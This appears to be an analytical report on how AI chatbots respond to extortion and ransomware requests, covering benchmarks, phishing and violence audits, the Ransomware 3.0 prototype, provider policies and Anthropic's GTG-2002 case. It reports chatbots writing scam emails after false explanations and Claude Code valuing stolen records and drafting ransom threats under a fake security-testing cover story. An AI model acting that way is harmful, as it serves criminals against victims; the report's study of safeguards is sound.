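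Even this benchmark has only four to 20 questions for each crime, with an average of about eight, so one changed answer would typically move a model's score for a crime by about 12 percentage points. The questions are also short, averaging 19 words, whereas a real attacker who wanted help with a negotiation would probably paste in the conversation so far, perhaps with the victim's accounts. The 16 models that Tseng and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, which are too old to show what current models do.

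Tseng and colleagues assume that everyone who asks one of their questions intends to cause harm. They acknowledge that lawyers, academics and teachers have good reasons to ask about crime, but they prioritise safety. Refusal therefore always counts as the right answer, and a model that turned away every ransomware victim and trainer would lose no marks. A benchmark for ransom negotiations would also need to include legitimate requests and count refusals of those as errors.

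*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, though both companies have since released others. It sorts requests into the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that screens text for harmful content. None is specific to extortion. The closest is probably non-violent crime, which also covers fraud, theft and hacking.

The share of answers that did not comply varied a lot by category. Across all the models, it was about 95% for requests about violent crime and 47% for requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it ranged from 17% for defamation to 92% for violent crime. For the versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 100% in several of the most serious categories but fell to 50% for weapons capable of mass harm. These figures exclude requests that the provider's service blocked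 before the model could answer, though this was very rare in the results for individual models.

Most models in the paper had about 200 graded answers, or roughly 14 per category if the requests were spread evenly. The 50% for weapons might therefore reflect about seven of 14 answers. With this much variation, even a precise overall refusal rate would be little help in predicting how a model would handle extortion.

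No benchmark team appears to have published a separate extortion score for a current model. The best available comparisons come from audits in which people posed as other kinds of criminals and recorded what the chatbots did.

### Phishing emails to older people

Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into revealing information or sending money. Like extortion, it requires persuasive writing and often involves a deadline. The consumer magazine Which? tested early chatbots on phishing, and Ramsey reported in *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* that both ChatGPT and Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, produced scam messages.

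Reuters ran a much larger test in 2025, and Carrier Management (2025) republished its report in full that September. Reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for emails to defraud older Americans. Apart from Grok, the chatbots mostly refused when the criminal purpose was obvious. All of them wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a false explanation. Four of the six also gave detailed advice on running a scam.

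The same chatbot could give opposite answers to the same request. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new conversation. Gemini refused one journalist's request and fulfilled a similar one from another journalist on the same day. For one request, ChatGPT and Meta AI each refused and then complied within minutes, while Claude and Gemini consistently refused. These results are a strong reason to distrust any test that asks each question only once, including the 14-question study.

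Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that chatbots generally have three layers of protection. Filters check the request before it reaches the model, the model's training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and more filters check the answer. Willner called the defences against fraud deeply imperfect, because they block some legitimate requests and let some criminal ones through. Companies also have a commercial reason not to refuse too often, since users may move to a more permissive competitor.

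Some of the messages were quite close to extortion, since they combined a demand for money with a threat. After first refusing, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek all wrote fake emails from the American tax authority that demanded immediate payment of an invented debt and threatened legal action. But these emails work only if the recipient believes a lie about who sent them, whereas an extortionist wants the victim to know that a criminal has the files.

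Reuters did not publish refusal rates for each chatbot, but its academic partners ran a more systematic test. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 40 prompts to each of six models through their APIs. The prompts were of four kinds, with ten of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. It counted an answer as help if it contained a phishing message, even one labelled as educational, and as a refusal if it was vague or turned to advice on defence.

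Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the prompts of at least one kind. There were only ten prompts of each kind, and seven out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but small differences between the others could easily be due to chance. Heiding and Lermen also do not report checking the grader's labels against human judgments.

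GPT-5 did well in this test, yet the Reuters reporters had little trouble getting ChatGPT to write phishing emails when it ran on GPT-5. These results do not necessarily conflict, since the reporters could keep talking to the chatbot after it refused, while the prompts in this test were fixed. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions and filters to the model.

The partners also tested whether the AI emails worked. The reporters chose nine messages that seemed especially persuasive, and Heiding sent several to each of 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link. Of the 268 emails in the study, 12 succeeded, or 4.5%. That is slightly below the 5.8% success rate the security company Proofpoint found for test scam emails its clients sent to employees. The 11% isn't comparable with Proofpoint's figure because it is a share of people rather than emails.

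Neither comparison measures uplift. The volunteers received no emails written by people, so the study cannot show how much the chatbots added. Heiding's earlier study of university students did find that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be as effective as human ones. Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison for ransom demands. A realistic one would be hard to run, because volunteers with nothing at stake could hardly show whether a company would pay. But researchers could ask professional negotiators to rate demands from chatbots and real gangs without telling them which were which.

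### Plans for violent attacks

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Gizmodo, they gave each chatbot two messages of context before making two requests, and ran each combination twice. This produced 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot.

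Across all ten chatbots, about 75% of the answers contained practical help. Perplexity helped every time, and Meta AI helped in 97% of its answers. CCStartup reported that only two chatbots declined more often than they helped: Claude, which refused in nearly 70% of exchanges, and Snapchat's My AI, which gave no assistance in 54%.

The researchers also recorded whether a chatbot tried to discourage the user. Claude did so in 76% of its answers, and the average for all ten chatbots was 12%. If that average gives each chatbot equal weight, the other nine averaged about 5%. Claude also discouraged users more often than it refused them, so some of its answers must have advised against violence while still providing something the researchers counted as help, or at least did not count as a refusal.

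The responses counted as help ranged from maps of a high school campus to advice on rifles and shrapnel, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. A campus map is harmless in most conversations, but giving one to a user who had shown an interest in school violence was a failure. The test therefore partly measured how well a chatbot connected a request with earlier messages. Gizmodo considered the findings striking, though limited in scope and statistical rigour. Google and OpenAI have introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

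### What these audits suggest about extortion

The audits give some reason to expect chatbots from different providers to respond differently to extortion requests. Claude was among the most resistant systems in both the phishing tests and the violence test, and Meta's systems were among the least resistant in both. It would be a little surprising if tests of extortion completely reversed that order. Results for other companies were less consistent. GPT-5 resisted most phishing prompts through its API, but ChatGPT helped in more than half of its answers about violence.

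A good record also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will refuse to help an extortionist in any particular case. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a data-extortion campaign in 2025.

An actual refusal rate is much harder to estimate. The benchmark *You Shouldn't Have Asked* and the CCDH audit both covered violent crime, but about 95% of answers in the benchmark did not comply, while about 75% of answers in the audit helped. The two tests used different systems, and the audit included companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. It also counted help with small, ordinary-looking requests. Since two tests of the same general crime can differ this much, averaging the results for phishing and violence would not produce a sensible figure for extortion.

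The rate would also depend on what the extortionist asked for. An opening ransom demand is easier to recognise than a phishing email, because the sender says openly that they have taken or locked someone's files, whereas a fake charity appeal can look just like a real one. Chatbots might therefore refuse to write demands more often than phishing emails. A later message about the price looks more like ordinary business correspondence. Sorting stolen documents can look like routine legal or compliance work, and almost everyone who asks about a company's revenue has a harmless reason. For these requests, the campus maps in the CCDH test may be a better comparison than the scam emails.

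A direct test would have to measure help with drafting demands separately from help with valuing stolen files, repeat each request many times and include long conversations. It should also include similar requests from victims and trainers. Without them, a chatbot that had learned to recognise criminals would get the same score as one that refused to discuss ransomware with anyone.

### Ransomware 3.0 and its ransom notes

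A laboratory experiment from August 2025 tested the writing of ransom notes more directly. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University asked whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without human direction, how good its decisions would be, and what traces it would leave for defenders to detect. They built a prototype and tested it only on isolated machines.

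The researchers prepared ten sets of files for each of three test environments: a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Each set contained between 200 and 500 files, including ten planted as sensitive. The researchers used two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They avoided commercial services partly because providers block such requests and may suspend the account. The results therefore do not show what ChatGPT or Claude would do.

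Both models produced a ransom note in every run. The notes typically addressed the victim by name, listed sensitive files, explained why the files mattered and gave instructions or threats. Refusals were common at an earlier step, when the model had to help read private files. The researchers counted refusals as failures in the success rates below.

| Environment | Larger model: read private files | Larger model: wrote note | Smaller model: read private files | Smaller model: wrote note |
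|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Company server | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Industrial controller | 40% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The larger model's low scores came mainly from refusals. In one run that Raz and colleagues examined closely, its reasoning was that the request would expose private data and that its policy required it to decline. The attack still continued, but without the contents of the files. The models also refused a few times when they had to destroy files, but no refusal prevented either model from writing a note.

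The perfect score for notes does not show that every note was personalised. Raz and colleagues write that both models consistently personalised their notes, but acknowledge that the note in the run they examined was not personalised, because the model had refused to read the files. The larger model failed at that step in most runs. Many of its notes may therefore have relied on little more than file names and details of the computer, although Raz and colleagues do not count how many.

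The researchers judged the notes themselves, had nobody respond as a victim, and did not compare the notes with the fixed templates that gangs already use. They suggest that personal details would make victims more likely to pay, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The prototype stopped once it had delivered the note, so the test does not show whether these models could handle a counteroffer or a bluff.

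The experiment also does not measure how the models would respond to someone who openly asked for a ransom note. Raz and colleagues wrote their prompts to get each task done and did not vary the wording to find out what the models would refuse. The experiment is still a useful warning about refusal scores, because a model can refuse one part of a crime most of the time and still complete the part that the victim sees.

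### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

During final testing, the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with antivirus programs. The security company ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. On August 27, 2025, ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware.

ESET's announcement described PromptLock as a proof of concept, and the company's longer account added that PromptLock might be unfinished and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. But ESET mistook an academic prototype for malware that someone might be developing for criminal use. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned the truth two days later. ESET added a correction to its article on September 3.

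Some coverage went further than ESET had. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Raz recalled that the prototype was presented as already "in the wild", meaning in use outside a laboratory, and said this helped the story spread. The team welcomed the attention to possible defences. It held back scripts and other material that attackers might have used. The program does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

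ESET still maintains that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is reasonable if the phrase means a working sample, but PromptLock should not be counted as a real attack, because it had no victims and no criminal is known to have used it.

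## What AI providers' rules allow and forbid

AI companies publish usage policies that list what people may and may not do with their models. A company can close an extortionist's account for breaking its policy. Some companies also publish a document that describes how the model should behave, and they use it in training, so it influences whether the model will write a ransom demand.

### What the usage policies forbid

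Seven large providers all forbid extortion in effect, but only Anthropic names it in its general rules for customers. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" fraud, scams, extortion, phishing and malware. Another section forbids creating or distributing ransomware and breaking into systems without the owner's permission. Anthropic announced that section in its *Usage Policy Update* (2025), after its models had become more capable of working through long computer tasks unaided. The policy's current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

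OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are shorter and more general. They forbid threats, intimidation, illicit activities and "malicious or abusive cyber activity", which clearly covers a ransom demand. They don't use the word "extortion", but their rules on child abuse list "sextortion", or sexual blackmail.

The other providers also rely on broad clauses. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits illegal activities, intimidation, phishing and malware. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists some crimes and adds "any other criminal activity". DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid content that may threaten or intimidate someone, as well as instructions for a criminal offence.

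SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the chatbot that xAI developed. It forbids hacking, defrauding and scamming, but mentions malware only to bar customers from introducing it into SpaceXSI's own service. Writing ransomware to attack someone else would still break its general rule against illegal activities.

The 2025 *Usage Policy* of Mistral AI, the French developer of the Le Chat chatbot, covered illegal activity and fraud but did not mention malware. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, a version dated June 11, 2026 forbids customers to compromise anyone's security, including by creating malware. Mistral uses the word "extortion" in its *Additional Terms*, but only when requiring customers to report content that glorifies certain crimes.

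| Provider | Version | Rule that covers extortion | Rule on ransomware and hacking | Exception relevant to security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Extortion, by name | Ransomware, by name; unauthorised access | Research and testing with the system owner's permission |
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | Threats; intimidation; illicit activities | Malicious or abusive cyber activity | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
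| Google | December 17, 2024 | Illegal activities; intimidation | Phishing and malware | Possible for educational or scientific work, or a large public benefit |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Undated | Criminal activity; threatening people | Malicious code and malware | None |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | August 14, 2026 | Illegal activities | Hacking | Official testers, or written consent, for getting round safeguards |
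| Mistral AI | June 11, 2026 | Illegal activity | Creating malware; exploiting vulnerabilities | None in the 2025 version |
| DeepSeek | March 27, 2026 | Threatening content; instructions for crime | Intrusion; malicious programs | None, though the ban on probing systems applies only "without permission" |

Anthropic's policy specifically covers writing content for extortion, while OpenAI's customers have to infer this from the word "threats". This difference matters little for an obvious crime, because demanding money for stolen files is illegal wherever these companies do most of their business. It matters more for people whose work resembles the crime, such as a security trainer who reads Anthropic's policy and may wonder whether a practice demand counts.

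Anthropic's exception for security work applies to its rules on compromising computers and networks, so it covers a company that hires someone to test its defences. The ban on extortion content is in the part of the policy on fraud and abuse, which has no such exception for that content.

### The five requests under each policy

The table below applies these policies to the five requests from the first section. None of the policies expressly permits a victim to negotiate with a gang, so "Allowed" means only that nothing in the wording appears to forbid the request. "Unclear" means a clause could cover the request, depending on how the company reads it. The clause behind each judgment is in brackets. The judgments interpret the wording and are not rulings by the companies.

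| Provider | Drafting a reply | Advice on paying | Simulating an attacker | Drafting a demand | Valuing stolen files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed if truthful (misleading information) | Allowed for a company (high-risk rules protect individuals) | Unclear (extortion content) | Forbidden (extortion) | Forbidden (extortion; confidential data) |
| OpenAI | Allowed if truthful (deceit) | Allowed if a person decides (high-stakes actions) | Unclear (threats) | Forbidden (threats; illicit activities) | Forbidden (illicit activities) |
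| Google | Allowed if truthful (deceptive actions) | Allowed (no clause against it) | Unclear (intimidation; educational exception) | Forbidden (illegal activities) | Forbidden (illegal activities; others' rights) |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Allowed if truthful (deceiving others) | Unclear (unlicensed professional practice) | Unclear (threatening people) | Forbidden (criminal activity) | Forbidden (criminal activity; private information) |
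| SpaceXSI | Allowed if truthful (misrepresenting information) | Allowed if a person decides (automated decisions) | Allowed (no clause on threats) | Forbidden (illegal activities) | Forbidden (illegal activities; privacy) |
| Mistral AI | Allowed if truthful (misleading content) | Unclear (professional advice) | Allowed (clause on threats concerns violence) | Forbidden (illegal activity) | Forbidden (illegal activity; privacy) |
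| DeepSeek | Allowed if truthful (false information) | Unclear (no reliance on answers) | Unclear (threatening content) | Forbidden (threatening content; instructions for crime) | Forbidden (unauthorised data) |

The providers agree about the extortionist's requests, so the differences between them mostly affect victims and trainers.

A truthful reply from a victim breaks none of the policies. But victims often bluff, for example by falsely claiming that they cannot afford the ransom or by inventing a delay at the bank. All seven companies have rules against deception, and none makes an exception for deceiving a criminal. OpenAI forbids "deceit" in the same line as fraud, scams and spam, which suggests that it had other abuses in mind. A provider seems unlikely to close a hospital's account for lying to a ransomware gang. Still, a negotiating firm that used a chatbot to write bluffs every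 day would be relying on the provider's discretion rather than the wording of its rules.

The rules are stricter about a chatbot that negotiates by itself than about one that drafts messages for a person. Anthropic forbids customers to create fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human when they are not. A victim could ask Claude for a draft, edit it and send it, but could not have Claude pose as an employee in the attacker's chat window. LURE, the system in which GPT-4 posed as a customer to question suspected criminals on Telegram, would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current ban on deceit and impersonation unless the researchers had the company's approval.

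DeepSeek requires users to label any output they "publish or disseminate" as AI-generated, which could apply even to a message that a person has checked. It is unclear whether a private message to an extortionist counts as dissemination. If it does, the victim would have to disclose to the gang that it used AI, which it may prefer to hide.

#### Advice on whether to pay

Paying a ransom can be illegal if the gang is under sanctions. In that case, the broad clauses that forbid an extortionist from using a chatbot would also forbid a victim from using one to arrange the payment. They would not forbid a victim from asking whether sanctions apply, because a victim who asks is trying to obey the law.

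Several providers also restrict professional advice. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain legal and financial recommendations before they reach an individual who might rely on them, and requires the adviser to disclose the use of AI. These requirements do not cover general business decisions, so a manufacturer could ask Claude to compare the cost of paying a ransom with the cost of rebuilding its systems. A consultant who used Claude to advise a sole trader on her legal liability for a payment would have to check the answer first and tell her about the use of AI.

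OpenAI's equivalent rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give others advice requiring a licence, so it does not cover a victim who asks ChatGPT directly. OpenAI also requires human review before a system automates high-stakes financial or legal actions, so software that decided on a ransom and sent the cryptocurrency without a person's approval would break that rule.

In 2025, Mistral AI forbade users from giving professional advice without proper qualification, including "any form of financial guidance". The clause seems to be aimed at unqualified advisers, but it could also apply to an IT contractor helping a client decide whether to pay a ransom. DeepSeek does not forbid victims from asking for advice about a ransom, but it tells users not to treat answers as professional advice or act on them.

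#### Rehearsing with a simulated attacker

The rules are least clear about rehearsals, where the executives have agreed to take part, nobody has stolen anything and the threats are fictional. The chatbot still has to produce the kind of message that the rules on threats or extortion describe. OpenAI and Meta forbid people to threaten others, which arguably does not describe a planned exercise. DeepSeek's broader wording covers content that "may" threaten, scare or distress another person, and a good exercise might well distress someone.

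Google has the most useful exception for trainers. It may set aside its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Google decides when the exception applies, so calling an exercise educational does not guarantee an answer. At SpaceXSI and Mistral, a rehearsal looks safe mainly because their policies have no rule against non-violent threats, which is weaker permission than an explicit exception.

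Providers' rules also restrict researchers who want to measure how chatbots respond to requests for help with extortion. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", SpaceXSI forbids adversarial prompting without official consent, and Anthropic forbids attempts to get round its safeguards without prior authorisation. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a ransom demand to see whether it refuses could therefore lose their account. Raz and colleagues gave this risk as one reason for testing their Ransomware 3.0 prototype on open-weight models. The risk may also help explain why nobody has published a separate extortion score for a current model.

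### How models should judge unclear requests

Usage policies usually depend on facts the model cannot check, such as who owns a set of files, so developers have to tell the model what to do when it doesn't know. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed guidance on this, and their approaches differ somewhat.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts with a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's. A training company can build a rehearsal tool on an OpenAI model and instruct it to play an extortionist, but those instructions cannot override OpenAI's rule against helping with real crimes.

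Under that rule, the model should refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour. When the user's intentions are unclear, it should help by default rather than assume the worst, but be more cautious if the request makes harm more likely or more severe. A stated purpose can count against the user. For example, the model may explain ransomware negotiations to someone who is curious about them, but it should stop if the person reveals a plan to extort a company.

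OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to leave more of these decisions to users because it values their autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Under the Model Spec, the model should also carry out most requests to summarise, translate or classify text that the user supplies, and it may assume that the user has the right to supply it. This helps a lawyer sort a client's files after a breach, but it also means that the model must recognise stolen files from other signs in the conversation, such as talk of a ransom or of pressure on the owner. The usage policy forbids extortionists from using the model this way, but the conversation may contain little to distinguish their requests from the lawyer's.

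*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, says that Claude usually cannot verify who is asking. Claude should therefore imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response across all of them. It should decline some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Other requests are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the answer can do little damage or is very useful to the other senders.

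Three of the factors that Claude should weigh are particularly relevant to extortion:

- how likely the answer is to lead to harm, given the plausible reasons for the request
- how much difference Claude's help would make, for example if the information is already freely available
- how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could reverse it

Anthropic gives no formula, but a simple inequality shows how the factors fit together. Let *p* be the share of senders who intend harm, *b* the average benefit of an answer to each of the others, and *h* the average extra harm that each harmful sender does with it. Helping is better on balance when:

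(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

If one sender in a hundred is an extortionist, Claude should help as long as the extra harm from each extortionist (*h*) is less than 99 times the benefit to each legitimate user. If half the senders are extortionists, the extra harm must be smaller than the benefit. The extra harm depends partly on the second factor on the list, the difference that Claude's help makes. For example, listing common pressure tactics adds little harm because security companies already publish such lists.

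Claude could agree or refuse to write a ransom demand, depending on the request. Trainers, novelists and students might all want a demand addressed to an invented company, and a criminal would gain little from one that resembled the templates gangs already use. A demand that quotes real patients' medical records has a higher *p*, because few trainers would put real records in an exercise, and a higher *h*, because the threat could do serious, irreversible harm. On this reasoning, the details of a request should often matter more to Claude than how the user labels it.

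Under Anthropic's approach, Claude takes users' stated reasons into account, even though it usually cannot confirm them. A harmless purpose is more likely if a user explains that her company is running an exercise next week. But if a user says he has copied a firm's files and wants the firm to panic, Claude has a reason to refuse even ordinary help, such as correcting the grammar of his next message.

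The constitution also contains a few absolute limits that apply regardless of the stated purpose. One forbids Claude from helping with cyber operations that are clearly meant to be harmful and could cause substantial damage. This would cover running a ransomware attack on a hospital but not writing a fictional ransom letter, so Claude has to use its judgment for most requests about negotiation.

OpenAI probably gives more weight to what an individual user has revealed, and Anthropic to who else might send the same request. The two approaches should lead to the same answer for most of the five requests. Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but the phishing tests showed that a chatbot may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in the next.

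### How providers enforce their rules

#### Refusals and filters

The first layer of enforcement is training. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic says it trains Claude to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to write malicious code or fraudulent content. Refusals at this stage come from the model itself and depend on it detecting what the user is doing.

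The next layer is a misuse classifier, a filter that checks requests and answers separately from the model. It only has to detect misuse, while the model also has to be helpful, so a provider can adjust the filter without retraining the chatbot.

Any filter for a rare crime has trouble with false alarms. In an invented example, a provider handles ten million conversations, 100 of which involve extortion. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 95 extortion conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Ransomware victims would probably be overrepresented among the false alarms, because they paste in real ransom notes.

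Anthropic tells customers that a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes the use of both automated systems and human review.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause affects legitimate users as well as criminals, and extortionists can still try to misuse models already released.

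#### Action against accounts

When a provider decides that a customer has broken its rules, it can act against the account. Anthropic may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end access. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and, after repeated violations, may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account. Google and OpenAI let users appeal, which could matter to a victim who loses access during a negotiation.

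Some providers may do more than close an account. DeepSeek may prevent a user from registering again, keep records of suspected crimes and report them to the authorities. Mistral may also report illegal use to the police. An extortionist can try to open another account under a false name, so a ban hinders them but may not keep them out permanently. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through a different account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them.

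Providers have not always explained how they enforce their rules. In 2023, the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed ten leading developers. Its *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten published what their models could be used for, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. OpenAI has since issued regular reports on misuse. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total includes propaganda and scams as well as cyber activity, and it does not show how many extortionists went unnoticed.

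#### Verified access for security professionals

Filters that block attackers also hinder professional security researchers, so providers have relaxed some safeguards for customers whose identity or purpose they have checked.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for customers whose work is affected by its real-time cyber safeguards. Customers who meet the eligibility criteria can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy does not list those criteria or the tasks that approval allows. ConductAtlas recorded that Anthropic added the programme to the policy in the November 2026 revision.

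In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which security professionals verify their identity so that OpenAI's safeguards interfere less with defensive work. Two months later, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out the company's plan to spread AI-powered defence more widely. It also acknowledged that attackers use the same capabilities to work faster and on a larger scale. Separately, OpenAI's usage policies allow it to approve otherwise prohibited uses for specific partners, but each approval covers only the agreed partner, use and conditions.

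These schemes suit technical work better than negotiation. An incident responder analysing a ransomware sample may run into a cyber filter, and verification could remove that obstacle. For a negotiator who wants a practice ransom demand, the doubt is whether the rules on threats and extortion allow it. Nothing in Anthropic's policy suggests that verified customers are exempt from those rules.

Verification is also little help to most victims. A small company that has just lost its files may have no security staff to apply and no time to wait for approval. It would have to use an ordinary account, and the model might not identify it as the victim.

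### Why open-weight licences cannot prevent misuse

All these layers work best when the model runs on the provider's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer cannot see the prompts, filter the answers or close an account.

Developers can still attach conditions to models that people download. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to obey the law and follow an acceptable use policy. Breaking these terms could give Meta grounds for legal action, but Meta would have to learn of the misuse and identify the person responsible. In its Llama 3 policy, Meta asks the public to report violations by email, which shows how much it depends on others to notice them. An extortionist already risking prison also has little reason to fear being sued over a licence.

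Some open-weight licences do not prohibit misuse. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Criminal law still applies to the model's users. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private work on a user's own computer, including document analysis. A victim company might value that privacy because it could give the model sensitive files and the most it would pay without sending either to an outside provider. An extortionist could use the model to sort stolen files with the same privacy.

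In 2025, Mistral AI's usage policy explicitly excluded its open-source models, as well as its products when they ran on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. The policy could therefore forbid a request in Le Chat but not apply to the same request when someone ran one of the company's models at home.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training. In the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models usually refused to read private files, even though OpenAI had no control over the machine. But someone who has a model's parameters can change them, and further training can weaken its refusals. Developers can also supply separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, but the person running the model decides whether to use them.

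Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because large models need expensive hardware. The host can impose its own rules, scan requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. An extortionist can avoid that supervision by running a model privately, but then has to buy or rent the hardware and usually settle for a smaller model.

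## Misuse found by AI providers in their own accounts

When AI companies investigate an account, they can often read what its owner asked the model to do. Several publish reports on the crimes they find this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a model's part in extortion in the most detail. The case involves the criminal mentioned earlier who used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write code.

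### GTG-2002

Anthropic called this case GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). A single operator stole data from organisations including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month. The operator threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the organisations' files.

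The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, according to the report's section on the ransom notes, but its summary says some exceeded $500,000.

Claude Code did much of the work of breaking in and copying the data. Anthropic also describes four tasks that it carried out for the extortion itself:

1. It pulled individual records, such as medical and financial details, out of the stolen files and organised them so that the operator could make money from them.
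2. It analysed the victims' finances and proposed ransom amounts.
3. It wrote "profit plans" that compared several ways to use the same data, including extorting the organisation, selling the data to other criminals and extorting the people whose details were in it.
4. It drafted a ransom note for each victim. The notes quoted the victim's own financial figures and number of employees, made threats based on the regulations in its industry, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours with rising penalties.

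These tasks cover both kinds of help for attackers, valuing stolen files and drafting a demand. Gangs already looked up their victims' revenue and threatened to report them to regulators, but here one person could apparently do this for many victims in a few weeks, without a researcher or a negotiator.

The largest demand was nearly seven times the smallest, so the operator was probably adjusting the price to the victim. Under the simple pricing model in the first section, an attacker can earn more by doing this. But a victim's financial records show what it could afford, which may be far more than it would pay to keep its files private. Anthropic writes that its model calculated "optimal ransom amounts", but gives no evidence that these amounts brought in more money than guesses would have.

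It is also hard to tell how much Claude decided on its own. Anthropic says Claude made strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands, but the operator had given it a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities. Anthropic says the file was only a guide, but does not show which choices came from it and which from the model.

### The published notes are simulations

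Anthropic's investigators created the report's profit plan and ransom note for research and demonstration, according to the company's shorter summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Neither is a real document from the case. The full report's caption is easier to misread because it calls the note a simulated one "generated by Claude".

The original notes contained victims' private information and could serve other criminals as templates, so there are good reasons to withhold them. But without them, outsiders cannot judge how persuasive the notes were or how accurately they described the stolen files.

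The simulations suggest what sort of advice the operator received. The simulated plan estimates the chance that extortion will succeed and recommends starting with the organisation before moving on to other sources of money. One of its options is to sell the data if the organisation does not pay, while also extorting individual donors. The simulated note, written for a different kind of victim, promises to destroy the data after payment. If the real documents were similar, a victim had particularly little reason to trust such a promise, because the operator had a written plan for making money from the same sort of data in other ways.

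Another simulated document contains negotiation recommendations, including the victim's weak points, an amount and a deadline. Anthropic does not report that any victim replied or that Claude answered a reply.

### The false claim of authorised testing

The operator's instruction file contained a cover story that the work was network security testing for companies that had agreed to it under support contracts. Such a claim is plausible because real testers break into their clients' systems with permission.

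The cover story could explain why Claude helped with the intrusions, but it explains the extortion much less well. A tester has no need to work out what a client could pay to keep its files secret, or to write threats to a charity's donors, so by that stage the requests were strong evidence that the cover story was false.

One of the simulated session summaries lists extortion as the ultimate goal. If the real sessions were as open about it, a plausible lie would not fully explain why Claude continued. The report does not give a reason. Claude may have given too much weight to the instructions at the start or treated each task separately, but both are guesses.

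### Anthropic's response and what it left out

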